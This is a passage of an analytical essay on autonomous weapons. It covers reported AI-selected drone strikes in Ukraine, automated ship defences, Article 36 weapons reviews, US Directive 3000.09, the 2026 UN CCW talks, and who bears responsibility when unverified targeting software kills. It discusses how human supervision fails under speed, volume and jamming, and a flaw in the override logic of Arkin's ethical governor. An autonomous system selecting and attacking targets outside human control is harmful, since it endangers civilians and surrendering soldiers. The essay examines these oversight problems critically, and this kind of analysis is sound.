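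People later flew other drones over the area and found what Kokhanovskyy called a couple of soldiers and one truck. OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026) adds that no recording shows the attacks, that he wasn't present, and that Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries didn't answer questions about the test. A Slovene report, *Potrjeno* ("Confirmed", 2026), says the scenes resembled those left by ordinary drone strikes and that the drones did not come from his company. The resemblance is consistent with his account, but also with ordinary drones having killed the soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed.

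If the account is true, the only safeguard it mentions was the choice of area. "Whatever is found there, in this particular area, will be dead," dev.ua quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying. That limit would protect civilians only if none were in the area, and it would not protect wounded or surrendering soldiers there. Without a recording, nobody can say whether the drones attacked any of these people.

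The July strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia left more evidence. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the *New York Times* investigation of 24 August into the deaths of a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from the attack and from other Molniya drones, and found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Experts also said they had read terrain images and code from an unencrypted computer, and that the code showed which kinds of target the software could recognise.

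| | What people reported finding | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Test near Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | A couple of soldiers and a truck, seen afterwards from other drones | That the ten drones had hit them, after software selected them |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Three dead civilians; drones with cameras and computers but no antennas; code for recognising targets | That no operator controlled the fatal drone, and that it had selected propane tanks as its final target |

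The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could steer the drones by radio or call them off. They don't show that the software selected a target, because a drone without a link could also fly to a point an operator had programmed. The target-recognition code supports the claim that the software chose the target, but the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials' account of that code. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Meduza notes that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

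The phrase "AI chose the target" may also be misleading about the cause of the deaths. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building near the gas station and exploded before reaching its target. On that account, the victims died because people sent an explosive drone to a gas station and its navigation failed, so better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them.

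Luckcuck suggests equipping a robot with an "ethical black box" that records sensor data and internal states so that investigators can check its decisions after a failure. Investigators could have settled most of these questions with such a recorder if it had survived the explosion. A drone without a communications link can't transmit the record before the explosion.

The limits armies announce can also change quickly. In June, Ukrainian officials and industry representatives said their country prohibited AI from making the final decision to attack a person. On 31 July, according to Meduza, *The New York Times* reported that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov had described Ukrainian tests in Crimea of AI systems that select targets independently.

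### Speed, volume and jamming

Defence against missiles at sea is the best case for letting limits on use make up for missing proof. If a missile flying at 600 metres a second appears 25 kilometres from a ship, the crew have about 42 seconds, which is too little time to study each track. The captain therefore decides in advance when to switch the defences to automatic. When the sea around the ship is empty, a mistake only wastes ammunition, so the captain can accept a system that nobody has fully proved.

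Conditions are worse when friendly aircraft are nearby, because many anti-ship missiles fly no faster than a fighter and speed alone can't distinguish the two. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to many problems, some of them systemic. More human control does not always help. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, believing it was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

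A large number of targets also removes the supervisor, but more gradually. At the pace reported in Iran, about 1,000 targets a day, reviewing each for an hour would take 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts. An army can keep up by employing more reviewers or attacking fewer targets. If it does neither, the approval becomes a formality. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a US congressional hearing (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the time or information to challenge the system.

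The deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has intensified this debate, but it can't serve as evidence about human supervision unless an inquiry establishes what part AI-assisted targeting played.

Jamming cuts the supervisor off completely, and extra staff can't help. Designers could make the drone hold its fire whenever it loses contact. A simple monitor can enforce that rule, and engineers can prove that the drone will obey it. But an enemy could then disarm every such drone by jamming it, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for building autonomous drones. An army that lets its drones attack without contact gives up human approval and veto, and has to rely on the limits it set before launch and whatever evidence it has about the drones.

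## What must states show before they field such a weapon?

Engineers can gather proofs and test results, and commanders can add limits and supervisors. Under international law, the state that wants the weapon must decide whether these are enough before using it in war.

### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds it. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so it covers imported weapons too. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are not, although the United States has reviewed new weapons under its own rules since 1974.

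Lawyers in a defence ministry usually carry out the review, with help from engineers and doctors. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. Article 36 doesn't specify what evidence they need and creates no inspectorate. A state doesn't have to publish its findings or disclose that it held a review.

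Partly because of this secrecy, nobody knows how many states comply. Estimates from the past decade or so usually find that about 20 or fewer are known to have a standing procedure. Whether a state has joined the Protocol is also a poor guide to whether it reviews its weapons. Ukraine's delegate told the UN expert group in September 2026 that some parties have no review procedure while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

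The words "in some or all circumstances" can make a review too easy to pass. Almost any autonomous weapon has a lawful use, such as attacking warships with no civilian ships nearby. Reviewers who stop after finding one may approve a weapon that an army then sends into a town. A careful reviewer also works out where using the weapon would be unlawful and restricts the approval accordingly.

Reviewers don't have to imagine every possible misuse. In another United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate pointed out that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its commentaries, accepts assessing a weapon by its normal, intended or expected use. He added that the law does not require perfect prediction. This standard is reasonable, since a rifle isn't unlawful just because a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. For an autonomous weapon, though, expected use has to include facing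 an enemy who hides tanks under nets and fakes surrenders.

### From a fixed object to a set of conditions

A weapon that selects its own targets does part of the work of distinguishing lawful targets from civilians, so the lawyers who review it need to know how well it does this, and its performance varies from place to place. By contrast, when testers fire a new bullet into gelatine and measure the damage, the result holds for every bullet of that design, wherever soldiers use it.

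| What reviewers need to know | Unguided shell | Drone that selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Can it hit a military target? | How widely shells scatter on a range | How often it attacks the wrong thing, for each type of target and surroundings |
| Can its user limit its effects? | Blast radius | Blast radius, search area, flight time and number of attacks |
| How long does the finding last? | Until the design changes | Until the software, the sensors, the area or the enemy's tactics change |

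The classifier that flagged combatants in a town illustrates the difficulty, because the share of its flags that were correct depended on how many combatants were in view. No examination of the drone on its own could tell a lawyer what that share will be. A useful approval would therefore state operating conditions, for example:

*armoured vehicles only; open desert at least five kilometres from any settlement; daylight; within ten minutes of a patrol's check; software version 4.2*

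Reviewers can then ask for performance data to support each item. If the developers tested only at noon, "daylight" is too broad a condition. If no test included a crew surrendering with a white flag, no data support the approval on that point.

Lawyers also need realistic situations to work through. UNODA (2026) describes a field manual by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, with scenarios on land, at sea and in the air and legal questions for each. The manual is meant to help states with legal analysis, but testers could also stage some of its scenarios and give the lawyers measured results.

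Approving version 4.2 of a weapon's software doesn't show that version 4.3 is acceptable, and states disagree about when a change needs a new review. The December 2025 draft of the UN group's elements called for a new review after changes with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. During the final negotiations, delegates argued over "substantial", and Britain proposed "material" because weapons reviewers know that term better. Under any of the three terms, a new radio driver would probably not need a new review, but retraining the detector should, even if its average score improves.

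None of the three words covers a change by the enemy. If the enemy starts using a new kind of net, the drone's performance can collapse even though its code hasn't changed since reviewers approved it. Reviewers can deal with this by giving approvals an expiry date or requiring the army to report unexpected errors.

### What the US directive requires

The United States has no duty under Article 36, but its policy is more specific about evidence. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Developers must minimise the probability and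 consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

After a software change, testers have to check that the safety features still work. They do this with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version to find anything the change has broken.

As written, these requirements address many of the faults described so far, including those an enemy causes by deception or jamming. However, the directive lets the department decide what "rigorous", "realistic" and "minimise" mean, so two test teams could do very different amounts of work and both comply.

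The best-known requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon. A person can exercise judgement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. This suits a captain who switches on a ship's defences when the sea around it is empty, but it could also describe an officer who sends a drone into a valley on the basis of a two-day-old report. The phrase therefore gives a reviewer little help in telling an adequate decision from a careless one.

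Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first, and the one responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. Before fielding, they must confirm that the weapon has performed reliably in tests under realistic conditions and that lawyers have completed a legal review.

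| Type of system | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|
| Drone that searches for vehicles or people and attacks without supervision | Yes |
| Weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No |
| Supervised system that defends a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects | No |
| Supervised system that defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel against objects | No |
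| System that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | No |

The exemption for defending crewed bases would cover a supervised battery much like the Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Missile attacks come with little warning, which is a good reason to automate defences but not to skip a review that takes place long before any attack. But the exemption removes only the senior officials' review, and the duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

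In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approval but not the legal review. Lawyers would therefore still have to assess a weapon under a waiver, when they may have the least test data.

### A policy under revision

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Such doctrine guides the staffs who choose and approve targets, while the directive sets the requirements a weapon must meet before those staffs receive it. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy.

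That period ended in September. It is unclear whether the department has issued a revised directive, or what a revision would require of testers. A comparison of any new text with the 2023 directive could start with the requirements to test against a realistic enemy, repeat tests after software changes and obtain a second senior approval. Each calls for evidence that a developer in a hurry might prefer not to produce. A shorter process would not necessarily be weaker, since the department could drop a committee and keep the same tests.

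A law Congress passed in 2023 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. A later law requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A Senate committee has also proposed rules, which would bind the Pentagon only if they became law. A statute would last longer than a directive, which the department can rewrite or waive on its own.

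### Who checks the tests?

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it doubted that the armed services would judge their own weapons impartially. The office approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major programme can't normally go into full production until the office has reported on it. Cheap drones bought in small batches may never reach the spending threshold for a major programme.

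In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The department argued that an internal review had found the office doing redundant work that no statute required and that slowed weapons delivery. It expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

The cut reduces independent scrutiny of the tests, though the services still have their own test organisations. A service that has promised a drone by a certain date has a motive to leave tests at dusk and in smoke out of the plan, and an outside reviewer with time to read the plan is the person most likely to object. Andreas Matthias asked who had read and checked the code of Arkin's governor, and fewer people in the Pentagon now have the independence to answer such a question.

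The department has also classified the office's reports. A list of the conditions in which a detector fails would help an enemy choose camouflage, which is a real reason for secrecy. But classification also keeps the evidence from outside engineers who might notice that 3,000 tests took place on the same range. A compromise would be to publish the number of tests, the variety of conditions and the number of violations, but keep the specific weaknesses secret.

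Project Agincourt would instead gather evidence from competitions, exercises and combat. Competitions are good at showing which system is best, but even that system may violate the rule too often to be fielded. Suppose ten drones each have a true violation rate of 1 in 100, and each goes through 50 staged surrenders. On average, six will finish without a violation, and any of those six could win with a perfect record.

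Exercises can test the weapon against soldiers who try to deceive it. Combat tests it against a real enemy, but the results are hard to score. Observers can often see whether a truck burned, but they rarely learn whether its driver was trying to surrender. Combat results also come only after an army has fielded the weapon, so they can't support the first approval, only later ones.

### What diplomats agreed in September 2026

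The UN expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) finished its work on the night of 4 September 2026. According to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026), all 128 CCW member states agreed on the elements. The elements are a basis for a future instrument and impose no obligations by themselves.

The group had no mandate to decide whether that instrument should be a treaty, and it could adopt only what every delegation would accept. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* notes that under this procedure, the final document often omits much-discussed provisions. Successive drafts show how several important sentences about evidence were dropped.

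| Text | What it required on predictability and reliability |
|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | States should ensure that users can "adequately" anticipate and control the weapon's effects |
| July 2026 draft | Identification, selection and engagement must be adequately predictable and reliable; requirements on traceability and explainability |
| Chair's proposals in the last week | The same properties, without the qualifier |
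| Revised draft of 3 September | Predictability, reliability and traceability, with less weight on explainability |
| Final report of 4 September | None of these properties, according to Human Rights Watch |

The group's chair described the final version to a preparatory meeting a few days later. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Earlier drafts treated testing and training as the way to gain that understanding.

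A duty to understand a weapon is different from a duty to make it reliable. Suppose tests show that a drone misses one surrender in fifty. Its commander now understands the drone very well, but it is no more reliable than before. The law of war may forbid him to use it where people are likely to surrender, but he would have to infer that from the general rules. If the law required adequate reliability, the state would have to decide whether that error rate was acceptable before fielding the drone.

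The draft report's wording on legal reviews became stronger over time. In December it said only that states "should" conduct them. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition to the group's March session, asked for the whole section on reviews and testing to become binding. By the last formal session before adoption, the paragraph on reviews contained the word "must". The United Nations transcript of that session records Türkiye's response that each state would conduct reviews according to its own existing obligations. Türkiye isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the stronger verb gives it no new duty. It added that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, which other governments would need to check a review for themselves.

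The draft of 3 September also dropped a paragraph on what states should do when a weapon fails review. Under that paragraph, which had appeared in earlier drafts, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully, with exceptions for training and countermeasures. Cuba, Chile and New Zealand objected or expressed regret, according to the United Nations transcript, while the Philippines said it understood the reasons. Using such a weapon would still be unlawful, but a state whose own lawyers had rejected a weapon would no longer be instructed to stop producing or selling it.

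Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Its delegate still called the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiations.

### "Adequately" predictable

Before the properties disappeared from the text, delegates spent part of the last week arguing about an adverb to qualify "predictable". Australia, France and Singapore wanted to restore "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Britain proposed "sufficiently".

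Nobody can predict exactly where a shell will land, so a rule that says only that weapons must be "predictable" either bans them all or requires less than it seems to. Australia's delegate said a weapon should be predictable enough for people to judge its use and for its functioning and effects to comply with the law of war. A reviewer can apply that standard to specific cases. For a gun on a ship in open water, it may be enough to know that the gun fires only at fast incoming objects. For a drone over a town, the reviewer would need error rates for buses, ambulances and people with their hands up.

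The qualifier is a problem because each state would decide for itself what is adequate. One army could accept one wrong attack in 100, another could demand fewer than one in 10,000, and both could claim to comply. Ukraine's delegate was less concerned, saying that requiring predictability and reliability was common sense because any responsible commander would want both. But a commander under attack may care much more about a weapon failing to detect tanks than about it failing to recognize a surrender.

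The four properties also measure different things, a point sometimes lost in the debate. A drone that always fires at anyone lying down is predictable but unlawful. One that errs at random once in 10,000 attacks is reliable, although nobody can predict which attack will go wrong. Explainability is whether people can find out why the system acted as it did. Britain's delegate pointed out that none of these terms has a distinct legal meaning. In technical use, she said, "traceable" means that people can reconstruct a system's data and decision logic, not that they can find the officer responsible.

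States also disagreed about simulation. The July draft called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments. When the chair's proposals referred to simulations without "realistic", Australia and Mexico asked to restore the word. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", since other evidence might be enough. Mexico could also accept a term the ICRC had suggested, "representativeness", which may be the most useful. Representative tests have to match the conditions in which the army will use the weapon, whereas a simulator can look entirely realistic and still set almost all its surrenders at noon. Ukraine's delegate gave "realistic" much the same meaning as "representative" when he said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

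### An instrument by 2028

At their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the CCW states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of that year.

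Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing a Swiss broadcaster, that most countries at the conference favoured binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. The mandate refers to developing an instrument because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate". Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

The United States holds that existing law suffices. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), US representatives told the expert group that the law of war doesn't require fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", which could restrict legitimate military capabilities unnecessarily. In March 2026 they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Existing law has the advantage of already binding every army, including those that would refuse to join a new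 treaty, and a fixed formula that suits a drone hunting for vehicles could make a ship's missile defences unusable. But good faith is a quality of the person who launches the weapon, and an officer can sincerely believe that a drone recognises surrender when nobody has tested whether it does.

The ICRC wants binding rules that would depend less on a weapon's ability to identify its targets. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting all others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is a military objective wherever it goes, but a civilian bus is one only while it carries troops, and it may return to civilian service between a drone's launch and its strike. Under the ICRC's rule, reviewers would need evidence that a weapon can identify tanks,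 but not that it can work out what a bus is being used for.

The rule would prevent armies from making some lawful attacks, including attacks on requisitioned buses, and reviewers would still have to account for surrendering tank crews and nearby civilians. It would also bind only the states that accepted it. But it would make the required evidence much easier to collect, unlike "good faith" or "appropriate levels of human judgment." After the conference, the ICRC said it regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

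### Does any of these texts set a number?

Article 36, Directive 3000.09 and the December 2025 draft contain no numerical standard of proof. The chair mentioned none in his account of the final UN elements. Even the limits on area and duration in the late drafts were general, and the ICRC's delegate told the group that they "don't prescribe specific thresholds".

Regulators do use numbers in other fields, such as civil aviation. The Pentagon's safety standard for military equipment, MIL-STD-882E, gives example probability bands for accidents. The lowest band, apart from the one for eliminated hazards, is below one in a million. For software, however, the standard says that failure probabilities are very hard to determine and can't come from historical data. It bases the amount of checking on how much control the software has and how severe an accident would be, but sets no measured limit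 on how often the weapon may attack the wrong person.

A single international limit on error rates would be hard to defend. Diplomats would first have to choose whether to count errors per attack, per person seen or per surrender, because one in 1,000 would be a very different standard in each case. A limit strict enough for a town might rule out missile defence at sea, and a government could present every death within the limit as acceptable.

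States could avoid some of these difficulties by declaring the error rate and confidence level they require before testing begins. A ministry might commit to fewer than one wrong attack per 1,000 surrenders, with 95 per cent confidence, under listed operating conditions. Its reviewers would know that they need 2,995 tests without a wrong attack, and that a developer who offers 300 has not met the standard. Other governments could dispute the standard, and the ministry couldn't quietly relax it after seeing the results.

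## Who is responsible when the behaviour was never verified?

None of the texts that govern autonomous weapons sets a standard of proof, so an army can field a robot before anyone has shown that it obeys its rules. Some philosophers think that if the robot then shoots a man who is surrendering, there could be nobody to blame.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, who later criticised Arkin's governor, introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn.

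1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he can foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. Nobody writes down the behaviour of a learning machine. It comes from data, and it may keep changing in use.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore foresee everything the machine will do.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the things it does.

The argument doesn't cover all software. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan quote Matthias's concession that people can always check and correct facts and rules stored in symbolic form. That exempts most of Arkin's governor from the argument, but not a neural network that recognises targets.

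In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons and added the moral premise that an army fights justly only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. He then considered three candidates for that responsibility.

The programmers may have told the army about the weapon's limits, in which case the army took the risk. Also, the more a machine decides for itself, the less its programmers determine what it does. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

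A commander who orders the launch of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose its target. Commanders already accept responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place, but Sparrow thinks holding them responsible becomes unfair once a weapon selects targets for reasons of its own.

The machine chose the target, but holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and a machine can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, even if they became good at telling war crimes from lawful attacks. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

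### Launching is a human act

The argument is weakest where it requires someone to have foreseen the particular killing. Suppose a man drives a lorry through a town without checking its brakes, and they fail. He couldn't have predicted whom he would hit, but people would blame him for setting off. A commander who launches a robot without adequate evidence is in the same position. She may not know what it will attack, but she is aware of that and could decide not to launch it.

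This reply covers most of the weapons discussed so far, because the evidence for them is thin, but it helps less when the evidence is good. An army could complete 2,995 realistic tests without a violation and keep the robot within its operating conditions, and the robot could still kill a man with his hands up, even though nobody was careless.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare armed robots to other engineered products, for which public bodies decide how often a failure is acceptable. Once a government has set that tolerance, who is to blame depends on what went wrong.

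| What went wrong | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The robot fails more often than the tolerance allows | Whoever built it or certified it |
| A commander uses it in a way the approval didn't cover | The commander |
| The tolerance itself was too lax | The public body that set it |
| The robot fails, but no more often than the tolerance allows | Nobody |

Simpson and Müller also require armies to distribute risk fairly, so a government couldn't set a tolerance that protected its soldiers by endangering civilians.

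The last row of the table is uncomfortable because nobody would be to blame for the surrendering people a robot killed while it stayed within its tolerance. Sparrow could object that an official has approved killings in advance for which no one will answer. But officials would have to answer for the tolerance they approved, and armies already accept blameless deaths when a well-made shell malfunctions or a careful soldier makes a reasonable mistake. A more practical problem is that investigators can't tell whether a death belongs in the first row or the last if no government has set a tolerance.

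A third reply is that responsibility doesn't require guilt. A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual committed a crime, much as a company can owe damages without anyone going to prison. This doesn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to blame, but compensation may matter more to the victims' families.

The UN elements agreed in September 2026 repeat the principle, adopted by the expert group in 2019, that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This principle rules out the excuse that the robot decided, but it doesn't settle which person is accountable, or what happens when many people each did a small part of the job badly.

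### A launch outside the tested conditions

Suppose the US Army has approved a drone only for attacks on armoured vehicles in open desert by day. An American major hears that enemy armour is moving past a village at dusk. She knows the limits and launches the drone anyway. It classifies a bus as a troop carrier and kills eleven civilians. Nobody has ever tested how the drone performs near a village or at dusk.

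**War crimes.** The United States hasn't joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, and disputes the court's claim to jurisdiction over crimes its nationals commit on the territory of states that have. Article 30 of the treaty normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted that phrase as virtual certainty, so taking a serious risk isn't enough.

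The major meant to hit armour, so she didn't intentionally direct an attack against civilians. It is also a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but she didn't know that it would. The ICC would probably have to acquit her.

Other courts have used a lower standard. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. It also convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995 that killed seven people. The judges found that the rockets couldn't hit a specific target from that distance, and they treated their use in a crowded city as an attack on civilians. A prosecutor could argue that this is similar to using a drone that can't tell a bus from a troop carrier. But the rockets were known to be inaccurate, whereas nobody had measured how accurately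 the drone identified targets.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility in Article 28, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, but Article 28 doesn't provide a way around Article 30's intent requirement, because the commander's forces must first have committed a crime. A drone can't commit one because it has no intentions. Article 28 could apply to the major's colonel, but only if the major herself committed a crime.

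**Negligence.** US military law is stricter. An officer commits dereliction of duty if she neglects duties she knew or should have known about. She can also commit involuntary manslaughter through "culpable negligence", a more serious form of carelessness. Ignoring the drone's approved limits is good evidence of dereliction and some evidence of culpable negligence. But a court might find the risk reasonable if her own troops were about to be overrun.

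Such prosecutions are rare. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

**State responsibility.** The United States is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which it has joined, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. This applies even though the major broke the army's own limits, because a state also answers for officials who exceed their authority. A lawyer for the families would still have to show a breach of the law of war, not just bad luck. Sending an untested weapon to a village without checking the road probably breaches the duty to take feasible precautions.

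Collecting compensation is harder. International courts usually need the state's consent to hear a case, and the American statute that allows people to sue the government excludes claims arising from combat or harm suffered abroad. Payment therefore often depends on diplomacy. In 1996, eight years after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

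In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court gave military contractors, such as the company that built the drone, a defence against claims over defective design. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The other barrier is the exclusion for combat. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the makers of the ship's Aegis system as well as the government. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims, reasoning that people harmed by wartime military action can't sue for negligence. Courts have since disagreed about how far the exclusion protects contractors who broke the military's instructions.

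### The same launch, after a warning

In another version of this case, the only difference is that the major had read a test report before the launch. It showed that the drone had classified a bus as an armoured vehicle in four of ten trials at dusk.

| Question | No tests at dusk | The report had warned her |
|---|---|---|
| Did she know that civilians would die? | No | Possibly, depending on the traffic |
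| Was she reckless? | Arguably | Very probably |
| Could her colonel be liable? | No, unless her launch was a crime | Yes, if it was a crime and he should have known |
| Did the United States break the law? | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Is the manufacturer exposed? | Hardly | Less if it passed on the warning, more if it hid it |

A 40 per cent chance of misclassifying a bus is far from virtual certainty, so if the major expected one bus at most, Article 30 might still protect her. If she knew that ten buses would pass, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one misclassification would be:

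*1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.994*

She would then find it hard to deny knowing that the drone would hit civilians. A prosecutor would still have to show that the expected harm was clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. The same error rate can therefore support a conviction for using the drone on a busy road but not on a quiet one.

The warning affects the manufacturer in the opposite way. If the company wrote the report and gave it to the army, it has met *Boyle*'s requirement to disclose known dangers, and the blame shifts towards the people who ignored it. If it kept the report to itself, it loses that defence, though it could still rely on *Koohi*. A company therefore has a legal reason to report failures it finds, but less reason to look for them, because *Boyle* requires it to disclose only dangers it knows about.

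The result is different again if the report was in a ministry database and the major never saw it. She knew no more than in the original case. The people who failed to send it to her may have been negligent, but they didn't launch anything, and each may have assumed that a colleague had passed it on. The state can't use this confusion as an excuse, however, because its own officials had the report. This is the closest the case comes to a real responsibility gap, and the cause is bad record-keeping rather than machine learning.

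### Making the operator sign

Arkin and colleagues proposed to close the gap with a "responsibility advisor", through which people accept responsibility before the robot leaves. They partly built it into MissionLab, the software they had used for the governor. It works in five steps.

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and a server checks them.
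2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The software displays each obligation to use force in plain language, along with real cases that raise similar ethical issues. The operator has to accept the obligations one at a time.
4. It displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the software passes the rules to the governor.

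The advisor also manages overrides. One operator can stop the robot from firing at any time. If the governor has blocked an attack, two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must give coded authorisation to make the robot fire. The operator must first read and tick off each rule that the attack might break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the option of overriding the governor to fire, so that human intervention could only stop the robot from firing.

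In the published logic, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided, so the same signal turns "fire" into "hold fire" and "hold fire" into "fire". Suppose an operator overrides the governor to stop an attack just as the governor withdraws its own permission. According to the published truth table, the weapons would then be free to fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, as long as the software applies it to the governor's current decision and not the one the operator saw on the screen. Separate commands to stop and to permit an attack would be safer and would leave a clearer record of what the operator meant to do.

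An experimenter tested the advisor by playing an untrained user in two scenarios. One was the Taliban funeral in a cemetery. The other came from video of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three men planting a bomb and were then told to kill the one who was only wounded. The advisor displayed the relevant rules both times, but the test didn't show whether operators would understand them or behave better after reading them. The team planned to study that next.

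Arkin and colleagues believe that this makes Sparrow's problem solvable, although they admit it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility. It does answer part of Sparrow's argument, because blaming an operator is harder to call unfair if the operator knew the rules, could have refused and accepted responsibility in writing. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens made a related proposal in 2015, in which a person of sufficiently high rank would agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the robot did.

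### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives a reason to distrust such signatures. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the failure, even if that person had little control.

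One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A control panel light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, when it had stuck open. Much of the early blame went to the operators, who were relying on a misleading display, as the Patriot crew in Kuwait were in 2003.

The same pattern appeared in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software kept changing its classification of her and that its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They also criticised Uber's safety management. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty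 to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but many others had contributed to the failure and only she was convicted.

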